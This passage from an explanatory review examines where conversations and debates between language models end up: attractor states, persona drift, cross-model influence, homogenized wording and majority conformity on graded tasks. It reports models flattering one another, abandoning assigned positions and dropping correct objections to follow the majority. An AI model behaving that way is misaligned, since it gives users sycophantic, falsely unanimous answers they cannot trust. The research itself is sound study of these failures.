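If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain would lead to a fixed point at I/(1 − s). They call this the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. A strength of 1 means the starting text makes no difference after 50 retellings, and a strength of 0 means it still matters as much as it did at the start. The example with a = 0.9 has a strength of about 0.995. Even a strength of 0.5 corresponds to a carry-over of about 0.986 per retelling, so the pull toward the attractor would be very hard to notice in a single step.

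Every combination of model, task and trait had a fixed point by this measure. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its scores soon clustered around zero. Attractors were stronger in tasks that gave the models more freedom, so they were strongest when the models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. A debate about an unsettled moral question is much more like continuing a text than rephrasing one.

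The attractor's position depended on the model. Texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral. Single replies were poor predictors of where a chain would end. In one task, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine retellings Llama's were much less toxic.

The fitted line can describe only one attractor per trait, but the positivity scores of the Llama 3 models' texts gathered around two values, which looks more like two attractors. For those models, the estimated position may lie between the two values where the texts actually ended up. Perez and colleagues checked their method by predicting the fiftieth version from the first ten and comparing by eye, which would catch a large error but not necessarily this one.

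### Does drift level off?

People often worry that agents in a debate will drift from their instructions. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, October 2025) measured this drift by comparing, at each turn, the probabilities that a model assigned to the next tokens with those that GPT-4.1 assigned when given the original goal and the same conversation. The measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

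In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B played customers with fixed goals, such as exchanging an item or changing a flight, in conversations with a service agent. The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band and did not build up as the conversations went on. Reminding the models of their goals at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. The reminders also raised the average rating that another model, o1, gave for how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character, from about 2.8 to about 3.4 on a five-point scale. Some models began to drift again after a reminder.

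The second experiment lasted eight turns. The models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while new requests pushed them towards chattiness and personal anecdotes. Dongre and colleagues estimated the level at which the divergence would settle by fitting a line to its change at each turn:

change in D = a′ + b′·D

When b′ is negative, high divergence tends to fall and low divergence tends to rise, so it should settle at −a′/b′. Reminders lowered this level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

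These fits are weaker evidence of a restoring force than they look. The carry-over a in the one-number model equals 1 + b′. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, b′ was −1.05, so the carry-over was about −0.05 and the divergence at one turn barely predicted the divergence at the next. Independent random draws around a constant average would give about the same slope. For the 8B model with reminders, b′ was −2.44, which implies a carry-over of −1.44. A system with that value would swing more and more widely and never settle.

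The experiments do support the more modest claim that the divergence did not keep growing over short conversations with a definite goal, but they are less informative about a debate of a hundred rounds. GPT-4.1 was also reading the same conversation, so it may have drifted too, and the measure would miss any drift the two models shared. If both had become equally agreeable, for example, the divergence between them could have stayed low.

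Whether drift grows or levels off matters less for a debate than it may seem. In the one-number model, a conversation with a = 0.9 levels off, but by turn 50 its starting point has almost no effect on it, so levelling off is reassuring only if the conversation settles at a good level.

### Explanations of the attractors

Feedback explains why conversations settle into a pattern, but not why two copies of Claude Opus 4 settled on cosmic unity and two copies of GPT-5.2 settled on career plans. There are several competing explanations for this difference.

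Scott Alexander's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares conversations between copies of Claude to an experiment in which the artist Gene Kogan had ChatGPT repeatedly redraw a photograph as it would look five seconds later. After hundreds of steps, every person in the picture had become a grotesque caricature of a Black person. Asking only for an exact copy each time had a similar result. Alexander suggests that the image generator has a very slight bias towards adding diversity, which accumulates with repetition until it dominates the picture.

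On his account, Claude has a comparable lean towards spirituality because of how models acquire a character. Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious. The model learns to play the sort of person who has those traits and takes on that person's other traits too, much as an assistant pressed to name a gender tends to choose female. He concludes that Claude is "kind of a hippie". The lean is too small to show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it accumulates in a conversation with no set topic. In the one-number model, this is a small b with an a close to 1.

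Another explanation is that the model slips out of the assistant character altogether. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for that character in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and oracle, and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main direction in which the roles differed. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, with the model's default character near the consultant end. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default character's average activations and those of all the other roles.

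Lu and colleagues also pushed models along the axis by adding to their activations during writing. A moderate push away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on other identities. A strong push made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, although Qwen more often invented a human life for itself. The axis was present even before chat training. When they pushed base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the Assistant end, the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with more helpful professions and fewer spiritual or religious callings.

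The team then had frontier models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. A model's position apparently depends mostly on the text it is answering, with little carried forward internally.

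That result suggests how replies might reinforce a pattern in self-play. A human user who asks for a checklist pulls the model back toward the Assistant range. In one case, Qwen was playing a broker of inside information, and ordinary requests for explanations gradually returned it to that range. A copy of the same model sends no such requests, and a slightly mystical message from it is the sort that draws a slightly mystical reply. Lu and colleagues did not test two agents talking to each other, so applying their result to self-play is an inference.

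*models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a MATS researcher's catalogue of the endings many models reach, suggests a third explanation. A long conversation between agents is unlike anything in a chat model's fine-tuning, so the model may fall back into "base model mode". Base models, which have had no chat training, are prone to repetition and gibberish.

The explanations make different predictions:

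| Explanation | Where conversations should end | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified bias | An exaggerated form of the model's usual manner, different for each model | A task or partner that keeps supplying other material |
| Drift from the Assistant | A voice unlike the Assistant's, often mystical, and similar across models | Ordinary requests, or holding the activations near the Assistant end |
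| Return to text prediction | Repetition and incoherence, as in a model without chat training | Keeping the conversation close to the kind seen in fine-tuning |

### Observations that separate them

GPT-5.2's behavior is the hardest to explain as drift from the Assistant. Its agents exchanged career plans in a manner very close to an assistant's. Nobody has measured GPT-5.2's activations along an Assistant axis in these conversations, but judging from its messages, it seems to have played the Assistant to excess. Amplified bias easily explains this, since a model that tends to build systems would build more of them with every turn.

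The spiritual pattern is less particular to Claude than Alexander's account suggests. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) turned every message of many dialogues into an embedding and traced each dialogue's path, a method taken from Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Each model's dialogues began in one region and ended in another, and the endpoints clustered by model with some overlap. In the first half of the dialogue, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached phases classed as spiritual or symbolic, and they stayed there.

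Four developers are unlikely to have given their models the same quirk by accident. A shared cause is a better explanation, such as similar training for warmth and openness or the mystical region that Lu and colleagues found at the far end of the axis. The classification should be read with some caution, however, because the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to place every dialogue on a six-phase scale that ends in spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression". Using a narrower definition of the spiritual-bliss ending, Anthropic found that it had disappeared from Claude models by the 4.5 generation.

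The OLMo checkpoints provide evidence both for and against the idea that the agents revert to text prediction. The MATS researcher took the crude repetition of the earliest checkpoints as a sign of base-model behaviour. But those checkpoints repeated an assistant's offer of help, which they must have learned in fine-tuning, and the leaf-emoji endings became dominant only late in reinforcement learning. If the agents had simply been losing the effects of their training, more training should not have produced a new pattern.

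A small experiment in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (May 2026) supports the same conclusion. Researchers asked Qwen3 1.7B introspective questions before and after its chat training. The words "philosophy", "reality", "existence" and "meaning" each appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers and in 25% to 34% of the trained model's. "Experience" and "understanding" rose from about 15% to about 35%. Chat training therefore seems to have strengthened this vocabulary, so losing that training should have weakened it. The comparison is imperfect because the base model produced gibberish in the chat format, so the researchers had to word its questions differently.

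Perez and colleagues also ran their chains on the base and chat versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 70B. Chat training moved the attractors for length and difficulty but left those for positivity and toxicity roughly unchanged, so some of the pull towards pleasant text may come from the original training data or from how developers selected it.

The amplified-bias explanation is also weak because someone can name the bias after seeing the result. Alexander describes concern for animals as Claude's most consistent trait, yet the conversations ended in gratitude and oneness, not appeals for farm animals. The one-number model suggests that this happened because the outcome depends on b/(1 − a), where b is the strength of a tendency and a is how readily the next message picks it up. A weak tendency with a high a can therefore beat a strong one with a low a. A message of thanks tends to get thanks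 in return, whereas a remark about chickens may get a polite reply and a change of subject. A fair test would measure a and b for many traits in short exchanges, predict which trait will dominate, and only then run the long conversations.

*'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* offers a related idea about which traits spread. Perhaps each turn makes the conversation a little harder to contradict, until it reaches claims like "everything is one" that can't be contradicted at all. If so, the agents in a debate might drift towards claims that nobody can dispute, and an observer could mistake this for agreement. The post also considers whether the models prefer bliss or retreat into it when confused. One reader thought Opus 4's delighted comments on its own transcripts proved the preference. The post's writer replied that calling a state joyous is different from steering towards it, and that Claude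 would probably praise many other states too. In Anthropic's exit test, agents that were free to leave usually did so before any spiritual language appeared, which supports the writer's view.

It is easier to establish that a wide range of openings leads to the pattern than to explain why. Kyle Fish, who ran Anthropic's experiment, told Asterisk that he had seen such exchanges before and had assumed they took far more steering than his generic prompts supplied. Most ordinary openings evidently lead to the pattern, at least for Opus 4.

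On present evidence, amplified bias is the best general explanation, because it allows for endings as different as mysticism and project plans. Drift from the Assistant may explain why the amplified trait is so often mystical, and a return to text prediction fits the word-for-word loops in partly trained models. None of the experiments measured the Assistant Axis in self-play, which would be the most direct way to find out how much this drift contributes.

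Pairing different language models would also test the one-number model. Suppose one agent adds 0.1 of a trait at every turn, the other adds nothing, and both carry over 0.9 of the level they read. The one-number model predicts that the conversation will settle at about 0.5, half the level that two copies of the first agent would reach. If one agent instead pulls its partner all the way into its own pattern, the two must differ in how much they carry over as well as in what they add.

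## Where debates between different models end up

Ko and Geiping (June 2026) ran this kind of test by having models debate copies of themselves (self-play) and other models (mixed-play), then comparing where the conversations ended. The seven main models were Claude Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano from OpenAI, Gemini Flash Lite from Google, Grok 4.1 from xAI, Nemotron from Nvidia and Qwen 3.5 from Alibaba. Most were small, and some were already old when the study appeared. An eighth, Claude Opus, appears only in the self-play results.

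Two agents at a time discussed one of 20 topics, ranging from the death penalty and animal testing to school uniforms and binge watching, for 20 turns. Both were instructed to give thoughtful, well-reasoned opinions in "a vibrant online discussion forum". One agent, the Supporter, also received a view to hold "intrinsically", and the other, the Opposer, received the contrary view. On tuition-free college, for example, the Supporter's view was that it would reduce student debt and benefit society, while the Opposer's was that it would cost taxpayers billions and attract students who might never finish. Each debate started with a neutral message.

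As controls, the researchers ran debates in which neither agent had a side, and they repeated debates with new random seeds to see how much the results depended on chance.

### Measuring where a debate ends

Ko and Geiping turned each message into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. They adjusted the embeddings for topic so that a debate about zoos and one about corporate tax could share a map. For models A and B on a given topic, let s(A) and s(B) be the points where each ends up in self-play, and let m(A) and m(B) be the points where they end up when they debate each other. Let v = s(B) − s(A) be the line from A's usual endpoint to B's. The study uses four measures:

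- The pull on A is the share of that line that A travels towards B: α(A) = (m(A) − s(A)) · v / ‖v‖². The pull on B is the same thing measured from B's end.
- The dominance of A over B is α(B) − α(A), which is positive when B gives more ground than A.
- Off-axis drift is how far a model moves to the side of the line, as a share of the line's length: δ(A) = ‖m(A) − s(A) − α(A)v‖ / ‖v‖.
- Pair contraction is how much closer together the two models end up than they would have done in self-play: C = 1 − ‖m(A) − m(B)‖ / ‖s(A) − s(B)‖.

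For example, suppose A's self-play debates end at (0, 0) on a flat map and B's at (10, 0), and that when the two debate each other, A ends at (3, 4) and B at (8, 2). A has moved 3 of the 10 units towards B, so the pull on A is 0.3, and 4 units sideways, so its off-axis drift is 0.4. B has moved 2 units towards A and 2 sideways, so both of its figures are 0.2. A's dominance over B is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so B slightly dominates. The endpoints are √29 ≈ 5.4 units apart in mixed play, compared with 10 in self-play, so the contraction is about 46%. Without the sideways movement, it would have been 50%.

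### How distinct each model's region is

A fifth measure, basin separation, uses only self-play. It is the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the closest other model, divided by the average squared distance of the model's own endpoints from their centre. Ko and Geiping treat a value above 1 as a sign that the model has a distinct region. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash Lite.

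But this measure can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance from any point to a set of endpoints equals the squared distance to their centre plus the set's own spread. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and Nemotron, Grok, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus all scored less than that. A model can score this low when its endpoints are widely scattered and a rival's are tightly bunched among them. Gemini Flash Lite had the most tightly bunched endpoints and was the closest rival to each of the other seven models.

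The silhouette score is better evidence of separate regions. It runs from −1 to 1 and compares how close each endpoint lies to its own group with how close it lies to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a score of 0.066, which is higher than random relabelling would produce but still very low. Grouping by topic gave −0.032, but this score is less informative than it seems because the adjustment for topic had already removed some of the difference between topics.

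Debates on different topics also didn't generally converge on one endpoint. They were closer together at the last turn than at the first for Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but further apart for the other five models, by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Opus. The first turn may be a poor baseline, since six of the eight models had exactly the same spread there, presumably because it reflects the researchers' own opening message. Where a debate ends still depends detectably on the model, but each model has a broad range of habits that overlaps with those of other models.

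The debates' distance from the opening topic was still rising at turn 20, so "endpoint" here means the point at which the researchers stopped them. Like Anthropic's free conversations, these debates were too short to show whether the agents would have stayed there.

### Who moves whom

Across 17 pairings, the two models' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer in mixed-play than in self-play. The one-number model of feedback, with equal carry-over on both sides, would have predicted about 95%. The distance shrank by 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, and by 52.7% for GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite, but by only 2.3% for Grok and Claude Haiku. Grok and Gemini Flash Lite ended up 1.3% further apart.

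Claude Haiku was the hardest model to move, with an average pull of 0.266. Qwen 3.5 (0.357) was next, followed by GPT-4o mini (0.442), Grok (0.517), Gemini Flash Lite (0.540), Nemotron (0.588) and GPT-4.1 nano (0.665). Haiku clearly dominated Nemotron, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Grok, but its advantage over Qwen was too small to distinguish from zero.

GPT-4.1 nano's place at the other end is less certain. It appears in the list of pairings with only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its figure may reflect that pairing more than a general readiness to follow. Grok and Qwen are listed twice, in opposite orders. Qwen dominated by 0.227 in one listing and 0.264 in the other, and the contraction was 9.0% and 11.7%, a rough sign that the measures are repeatable.

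Chance variation can also look like influence. Suppose A's self-play debate on zoos happened to end off to one side of A's normal range. The line from there to B's endpoint would slant back past that range, so an ordinary debate by A would seem to have moved towards B even if B had no effect on it. In a space of 384 dimensions, nearly all random variation is sideways to that line, so this inflates the pull, especially for models whose endpoints vary most from run to run. It probably doesn't explain Haiku's result, because Haiku's endpoints were about four times as scattered across topics as Gemini Flash Lite's, yet the pull on Haiku was half as large. Contraction is a safer measure because it only compares two distances.

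On average, each model moved about half of the way to its partner's self-play endpoint, which should have brought the two almost together. The distance between them shrank by only a quarter, because most of what remained lay off the line between their self-play endpoints. Drift away from this line averaged 0.817. As a control, the researchers replaced each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint on another topic, which gave 0.752. So most of the drift is ordinary variation between topics, and a small part, 0.065, appears only when different models meet.

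An informal trial in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* shows what movement off the line might look like. In an open conversation, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil" that stood for recognition between AIs, wrote a covenant to honour it, and performed a "rite of encoding". Sonnet then said that they were stuck in a pattern and proposed to stop. Grok agreed in the same ritual language, and they finished by exchanging a wave emoji between two black squares. The ritual developed from contributions by both models, since Sonnet proposed the colour and Grok named it, but similar near-silent endings also occur in self-play.

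The order of averaging also affects the results. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing pairs, the mean contraction rose to 44.0% and the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They therefore treat the topic-by-topic figures as the real result. They also repeated the analysis with a second embedding model, which gave similar contractions for most pairs (70.4% for the two OpenAI models, for example) but changed the figure for Grok and Gemini Flash Lite from −1.3% to −13.4%. Both embedding models compare sentences in much the same way, so a very different method might still give different results.

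In groups, influence also depends on which agents the others choose to answer. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) reports a simulation in October 2026 with agents from five families of open models. Agents of every family preferred to engage with those built on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and the other families avoided agents built on Magistral. The study measured engagement, not changes in style, but an agent that others read more often has more chances to shape what they write.

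### Habits that pass from one model to another

To find out what kind of text each region of the map represents, Ko and Geiping had gpt-oss-20b score every message for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (comments on the conversation itself).

Claude Haiku's most distinctive trait was meta-commentary, or commenting on the conversation itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.33 in self-play, compared with 0.12 for Qwen, the next highest model. Haiku's score rose during the debates, from under 0.07 in the first turns to almost 0.5 in the last. Its partners also scored higher than in their own self-play, by 0.15 on average. Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, the most flattering models in self-play, also spread flattery the most, raising their partners' scores by about 0.1.

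In a debate about banning mobile phones, Haiku asked Gemini Flash Lite whether they had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight". Haiku later described a loop in which Gemini stated a position, Haiku complicated it, Gemini absorbed the complication, and the discussion became more abstract. Gemini accepted that description too, so Haiku's warning about premature consensus only led to more agreement.

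Gemini Flash Lite's debate with GPT-4o mini on school uniforms turned into an exchange of compliments, with each agent thanking the other for its dedication in nearly the same words. Claude Haiku's self-play debate on New Year's resolutions ended in phrases such as "Stillness shared". So a set topic did not always prevent the endings seen in conversations without a task.

Averaged over all the debates, agents became more agreeable and more certain between the first three turns and the last three, and gave fewer reasons. Agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and positive sentiment rose from 0.16 to 0.48. Rebuttal fell from 16% to 6% of each message, and hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10. The score for reasoning from logic and evidence, as opposed to feeling, fell from 0.41 to −0.19.

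These scores all come from one fairly small judge model, which may score polite phrasing as agreement, so they are better for comparing models or turns than for measuring how much flattery a debate contained. The instructions may also have encouraged the drift towards politeness, since they asked agents to be thoughtful forum contributors rather than advocates who had to win. Service errors cut short some of Qwen's debates, so its behavior in late turns is uncertain.

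### Wording narrows more than meaning

Homogenization can affect agents' wording, their ideas, or both, and Ko and Geiping measured the two separately. For wording, they calculated the entropy of each message's vocabulary, H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), where p(w) is word w's share of the message. Entropy is high when a message spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary and low when it repeats a few words. They also measured how much of each message's word sequence reappeared in the next. For meaning, they compared the embeddings of successive messages.

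Vocabulary entropy fell steadily over the debates, and the overlap in wording generally rose. For the GPT models, Gemini and Nemotron, the overlap levelled off at about 0.67 to 0.85, where 1 would be an exact copy. For Grok and Claude, it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. Similarity of meaning didn't rise with the overlap, and in several cases it stayed flat or fell while the conversations moved further from their starting topic.

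This can happen when agents keep a template and change what goes into it. An agent can write "your commitment to this is inspiring" about regulation, then education, then community, so that its wording becomes uniform while the embedding keeps moving. GPT-4.1 nano did something close to this when it debated itself on phones in schools, restating a general point about responsible citizenship in nearly identical paraphrases. The gap between wording and embedding can't be equally large for every model, though. Two messages that share 80% of their wording can hardly differ much in meaning, so for the GPT models and Gemini a flat line probably means that successive messages were similar all along.

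Both kinds of measure can mislead. Vocabulary entropy falls whenever messages get shorter, even if nothing repeats. An embedding can keep moving because the text is changing, even if the argument isn't progressing. Claude Haiku repeated few phrases, but by the end nearly half of what it contributed was comments on the conversation itself.

Agents may narrow their wording partly because models copy their partners' vocabulary more than people do. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (May 2026), a study of conversations between people and models in eight languages, found that models moved much too far towards the user's choice of words, including small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". People adapted to models about as much as they adapt to other people. The study did not test conversations between two models, where each may over-adapt to wording that the other has already over-adapted to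 it.

### Where the positions go

Debaters' tone and vocabulary can settle even when their positions do not. Ko and Geiping measured each agent's stance after every turn by having it rate six statements on the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the whole conversation in its context. The statements were balanced between the two sides. Asking how correct each statement was, instead of how much the agent agreed with it, gave very similar results.

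When neither agent had a side, copies of one model settled at that model's own level of support. They did not drift to the middle, nor did they push each other to extremes, as one might expect of two agents with the same leaning. Grok settled higher than the others, and Claude Haiku settled below the scale's midpoint of 3. These levels are averages over topics as different as zoos and the corporate tax rate, so they partly reflect how readily a model endorses any proposal it is given.

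When different models debated each other with assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen generally softened towards neutrality, whether they were Supporters or Opposers. Some GPT agents that started as Opposers became more supportive during the debate. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned towards support when it had no assigned side, so this may be its usual position rather than resistance to argument. An Opposer that held its side for just as long despite leaning towards support would be better evidence of resistance.

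The map and the questionnaires did not always match. Gemini and GPT agents whose messages moved closer together also moderated their views. Grok's messages came to resemble its partners', but its stance stayed well apart from theirs. Agents can evidently sound alike and still disagree, so text similarity does not measure consensus.

Talking can also change agents' answers to questions they were not debating. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* gave six models two belief surveys from psychology, one on whether the world is good, safe and enticing and the other on matters such as human nature and the source of morality. Each model answered once without any prior conversation and once with a finished 60-message self-play dialogue in its context. The dialogue shifted the answers in consistent directions. A single questionnaire on the debate topic would not detect these changes.

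### A later experiment with mixed pairs

The closest later study, *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, October 2026), measures positions rather than styles, so it is not a replication. The researchers ran 480 debates of 20 rounds each on whether human activity or natural processes are the main cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in all four combinations. One agent, the Discussant, had no assigned view. The other, the Opponent, had to argue for human causes, argue for natural causes, or stay neutral. Each agent rated the question before the debate, after every round and at the end, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which 6 is the strongest support for human causes.

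| Discussant | Opponent | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 1.47 | 0.21 | −1.26 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 1.85 | 1.60 | −0.25 |
| Luna | Gemini | 2.20 | 3.03 | +0.83 |
| Gemini | Luna | 1.63 | 2.33 | +0.70 |

Pairs of the same model narrowed the gap between their ratings, while pairs of different models widened it. With 120 debates in each row, only the narrowing between the two Gemini agents is small enough to be due to chance. Mixed pairs therefore need not move towards a compromise, but two models and one topic are too few to show that they usually diverge. This doesn't contradict Ko and Geiping's average contraction of 23.6%, which concerns the style and content of messages.

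When two Luna agents debated, the Discussant started at about 5.9 and hardly moved, while the Opponent rose by 1.23 points on average, abandoning its assigned side for the view Luna expresses without instructions. Luna Opponents moved almost as far (1.16) against Gemini. Gemini Discussants moved the other way, towards natural causes, whichever model they faced. An agent's final view depended more on its own model than on its partner's arguments. Telling the Opponent to manipulate the Discussant made no consistent difference.

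Siahkamari and colleagues also required each agent to accept, reject or ignore its partner's latest argument. Discussants accepted 90% of the time and Opponents 87%, but over all 480 debates the average gap between the partners' ratings was 1.79 points both before and after the debate. The researchers also kept a running score for each agent, moving it one point towards the partner for every acceptance and one point away for every rejection. This score matched the agent's own rating only about a third of the time. Despite accepting so many arguments, many partners were no closer to each other at the end, and the Gemini Discussants had on average moved away from the scientific consensus that human activity is the main cause of climate change.

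## Agreement without correction on questions that have answers

In the climate experiment, agents accepted about nine arguments out of ten, and some still moved away from the scientific consensus. One topic can't show how often debate has this effect, so researchers use large sets of questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics, exam questions and computer code. With the answer key, they can distinguish agreement reached because one agent found a mistake from agreement reached because one gave in, which look much the same in a transcript.

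### The standard procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the procedure that most of these experiments still follow:

1. Each agent gets the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing the others' work.
2. The program asks each agent the question again and adds everyone's answers and reasoning from the previous round. If these are too long for the context window, a model summarizes them.
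3. Each agent writes an updated answer. The usual prompt tells it to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice".
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three, and then takes the majority answer.

Du and colleagues reported that debate beat a single model on six tasks, including factual questions and choosing chess moves, even when the single model reasoned step by step or criticized its own answer. They also found that debate made models less likely to state false facts they were unsure of.

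A debate can beat a single answer even if the arguments don't help, because it also gives the group several answers to vote on and a second attempt at the question. A single model can get these benefits by answering several times and taking the most common answer, or by reviewing its own work. Later studies therefore compared debate with these methods. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Choi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently when both methods combined the answers in the same way. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate designs on nine benchmarks and found that they did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods, even with more computation.

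### Three agents and a yes/no question

Debate can produce agreement without improving the answer. For example, suppose three agents independently answer a yes/no question, each with a 60% chance of being right.

| Opening answers | Probability | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | 0.6³ = 21.6% | Right |
| Two right, one wrong | 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2% | Right |
| One right, two wrong | 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 28.8% | Wrong |
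| Three wrong | 0.4³ = 6.4% | Wrong |

The agents are unanimous 28% of the time, and then they are right 77% of the time (21.6/28). When they split two to one, the majority is right only 60% of the time, so unanimity is some evidence that the answer is right. Over all cases, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time.

If the models then debate and the minority always adopts the majority's answer, the group is unanimous every time and right 65% of the time, the same as a majority vote without debate. A unanimous answer is therefore no more likely to be right than a majority vote. The share of cases with a unanimous wrong answer rises from 6.4% to 35.2%.

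The lone dissenter has only a 40% chance of being right once the other two agents have disagreed with it (28.8/72). An agent aiming only for a correct answer should therefore switch, unless it has some special reason to trust its own working. Each agent acts sensibly, but the person who reads the result can't tell that one of them had disagreed.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their opening unanimity is weaker evidence than the 77% suggests. A debate can't change the result of the vote if agents only join the majority, so where accuracy rises or falls, some agents must have left the majority or the group must have started without one.

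### How quickly disagreement disappears

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, studied a similar case. Seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max, judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, which Shu could check by running tests. The models first voted independently. In each of three further rounds, they saw one another's verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again.

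On the 291 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict throughout, the judges were unanimous 39.5% of the time before the debate, 95.2% after the first round and 99.3% by the third. The majority was right 91.8% of the time before the debate and 92.4% after it. Before the debate, 8 of the 24 wrong majority verdicts were unanimous, and afterwards all 22 were. When a judge changed its vote in the first round, it moved towards the majority of its peers 96.3% of the time.

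A split vote was only a weak warning of an early error. Shu emphasizes that two thirds of the early errors came with a split vote, but about three fifths of all the early votes were split. By these figures, the majority was wrong in about 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. Narrow splits were a much stronger warning. Over all 600 pieces, the blind majority was right 65.3% of the time when the vote was four to three and 85.5% of the time otherwise. Those contested pieces were also the most likely to drop out of the experiment because a judge's reply was unreadable, so the 291 that remained were the easier ones.

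Shu then varied what the judges saw before their second vote, using 280 pieces of code with readable verdicts in every condition:

| Before voting again, each judge saw | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First vote) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts presented as its peers' | 78.2% |
| Only a request to take a careful second look | 83.6% |
| Its peers' real verdicts without reasoning | about 90% |
| Its peers' real verdicts and reasoning | about 94% |

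Most of the convergence happened when the judges heard nothing from each other, perhaps because different models lean towards the same default when asked to reconsider. Peers mainly affected the direction of the change. With random verdicts, 89.5% of the judges that switched moved towards the random majority. The arguments added about four percentage points of unanimity, which may overstate their effect because including them also made the prompt longer. In one case, a judge that had correctly caught a bug withdrew its objection on the grounds that most reviewers had approved the code.

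The judges switched at very different rates. On the same code, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. A smaller test on mathematics problems showed a similar pattern. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and unanimous errors rose from 1 to 7 out of 141.

The lost information is hard to recover by reading the transcript. Shu cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which a model read each full debate and overturned the majority when it thought the minority was right. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

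### Why similar agents follow the majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, derived this tendency mathematically. They assume that a model doesn't go straight from text to answer. It first infers a "concept" θ, roughly its idea of what the question is about and how to answer it, and then writes a reply that expresses that concept. For a question x and the other agents' replies z₁ to zₙ, the probability that the model infers θ is proportional to

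P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

The first two factors reflect the model's prior leaning and the question. Each reply contributes one more factor, so many similar replies can outweigh both. Suppose the question favours concept B over concept A by 20 to 1, and each reply supporting A is 1.5 times as likely under A as under B. Seven such replies multiply the odds for A by about 17, which isn't enough. Eight multiply them by about 26, so the model now gives A the higher probability, even though the replies all had the same content.

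They prove three results from this. If all the agents are copies of one model, the chance that a round changes the most likely concept goes to zero as the number of agents grows. As the number of replies sharing a concept grows, the next reply depends in the limit on that concept alone. Finally, the group's expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. Adding copies doesn't help with a shared misconception, because the copies probably learned it from the same training data.

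These results depend heavily on their assumptions. The formula multiplies the replies as if they were independent pieces of evidence. Ten copies of a model that repeat one error provide little more evidence than one copy, and an ideal reasoner who knew this would discount them, but the agents in the theorem don't. The theorem also requires that the question and the replies influence the answer only through the concept, which excludes an agent that simply copies a popular answer. The first two results are limits for very large groups, so they give little information about groups of three. The first also predicts a static debate in which the group's view never changes, whereas real debates do overturn majorities, in both directions.

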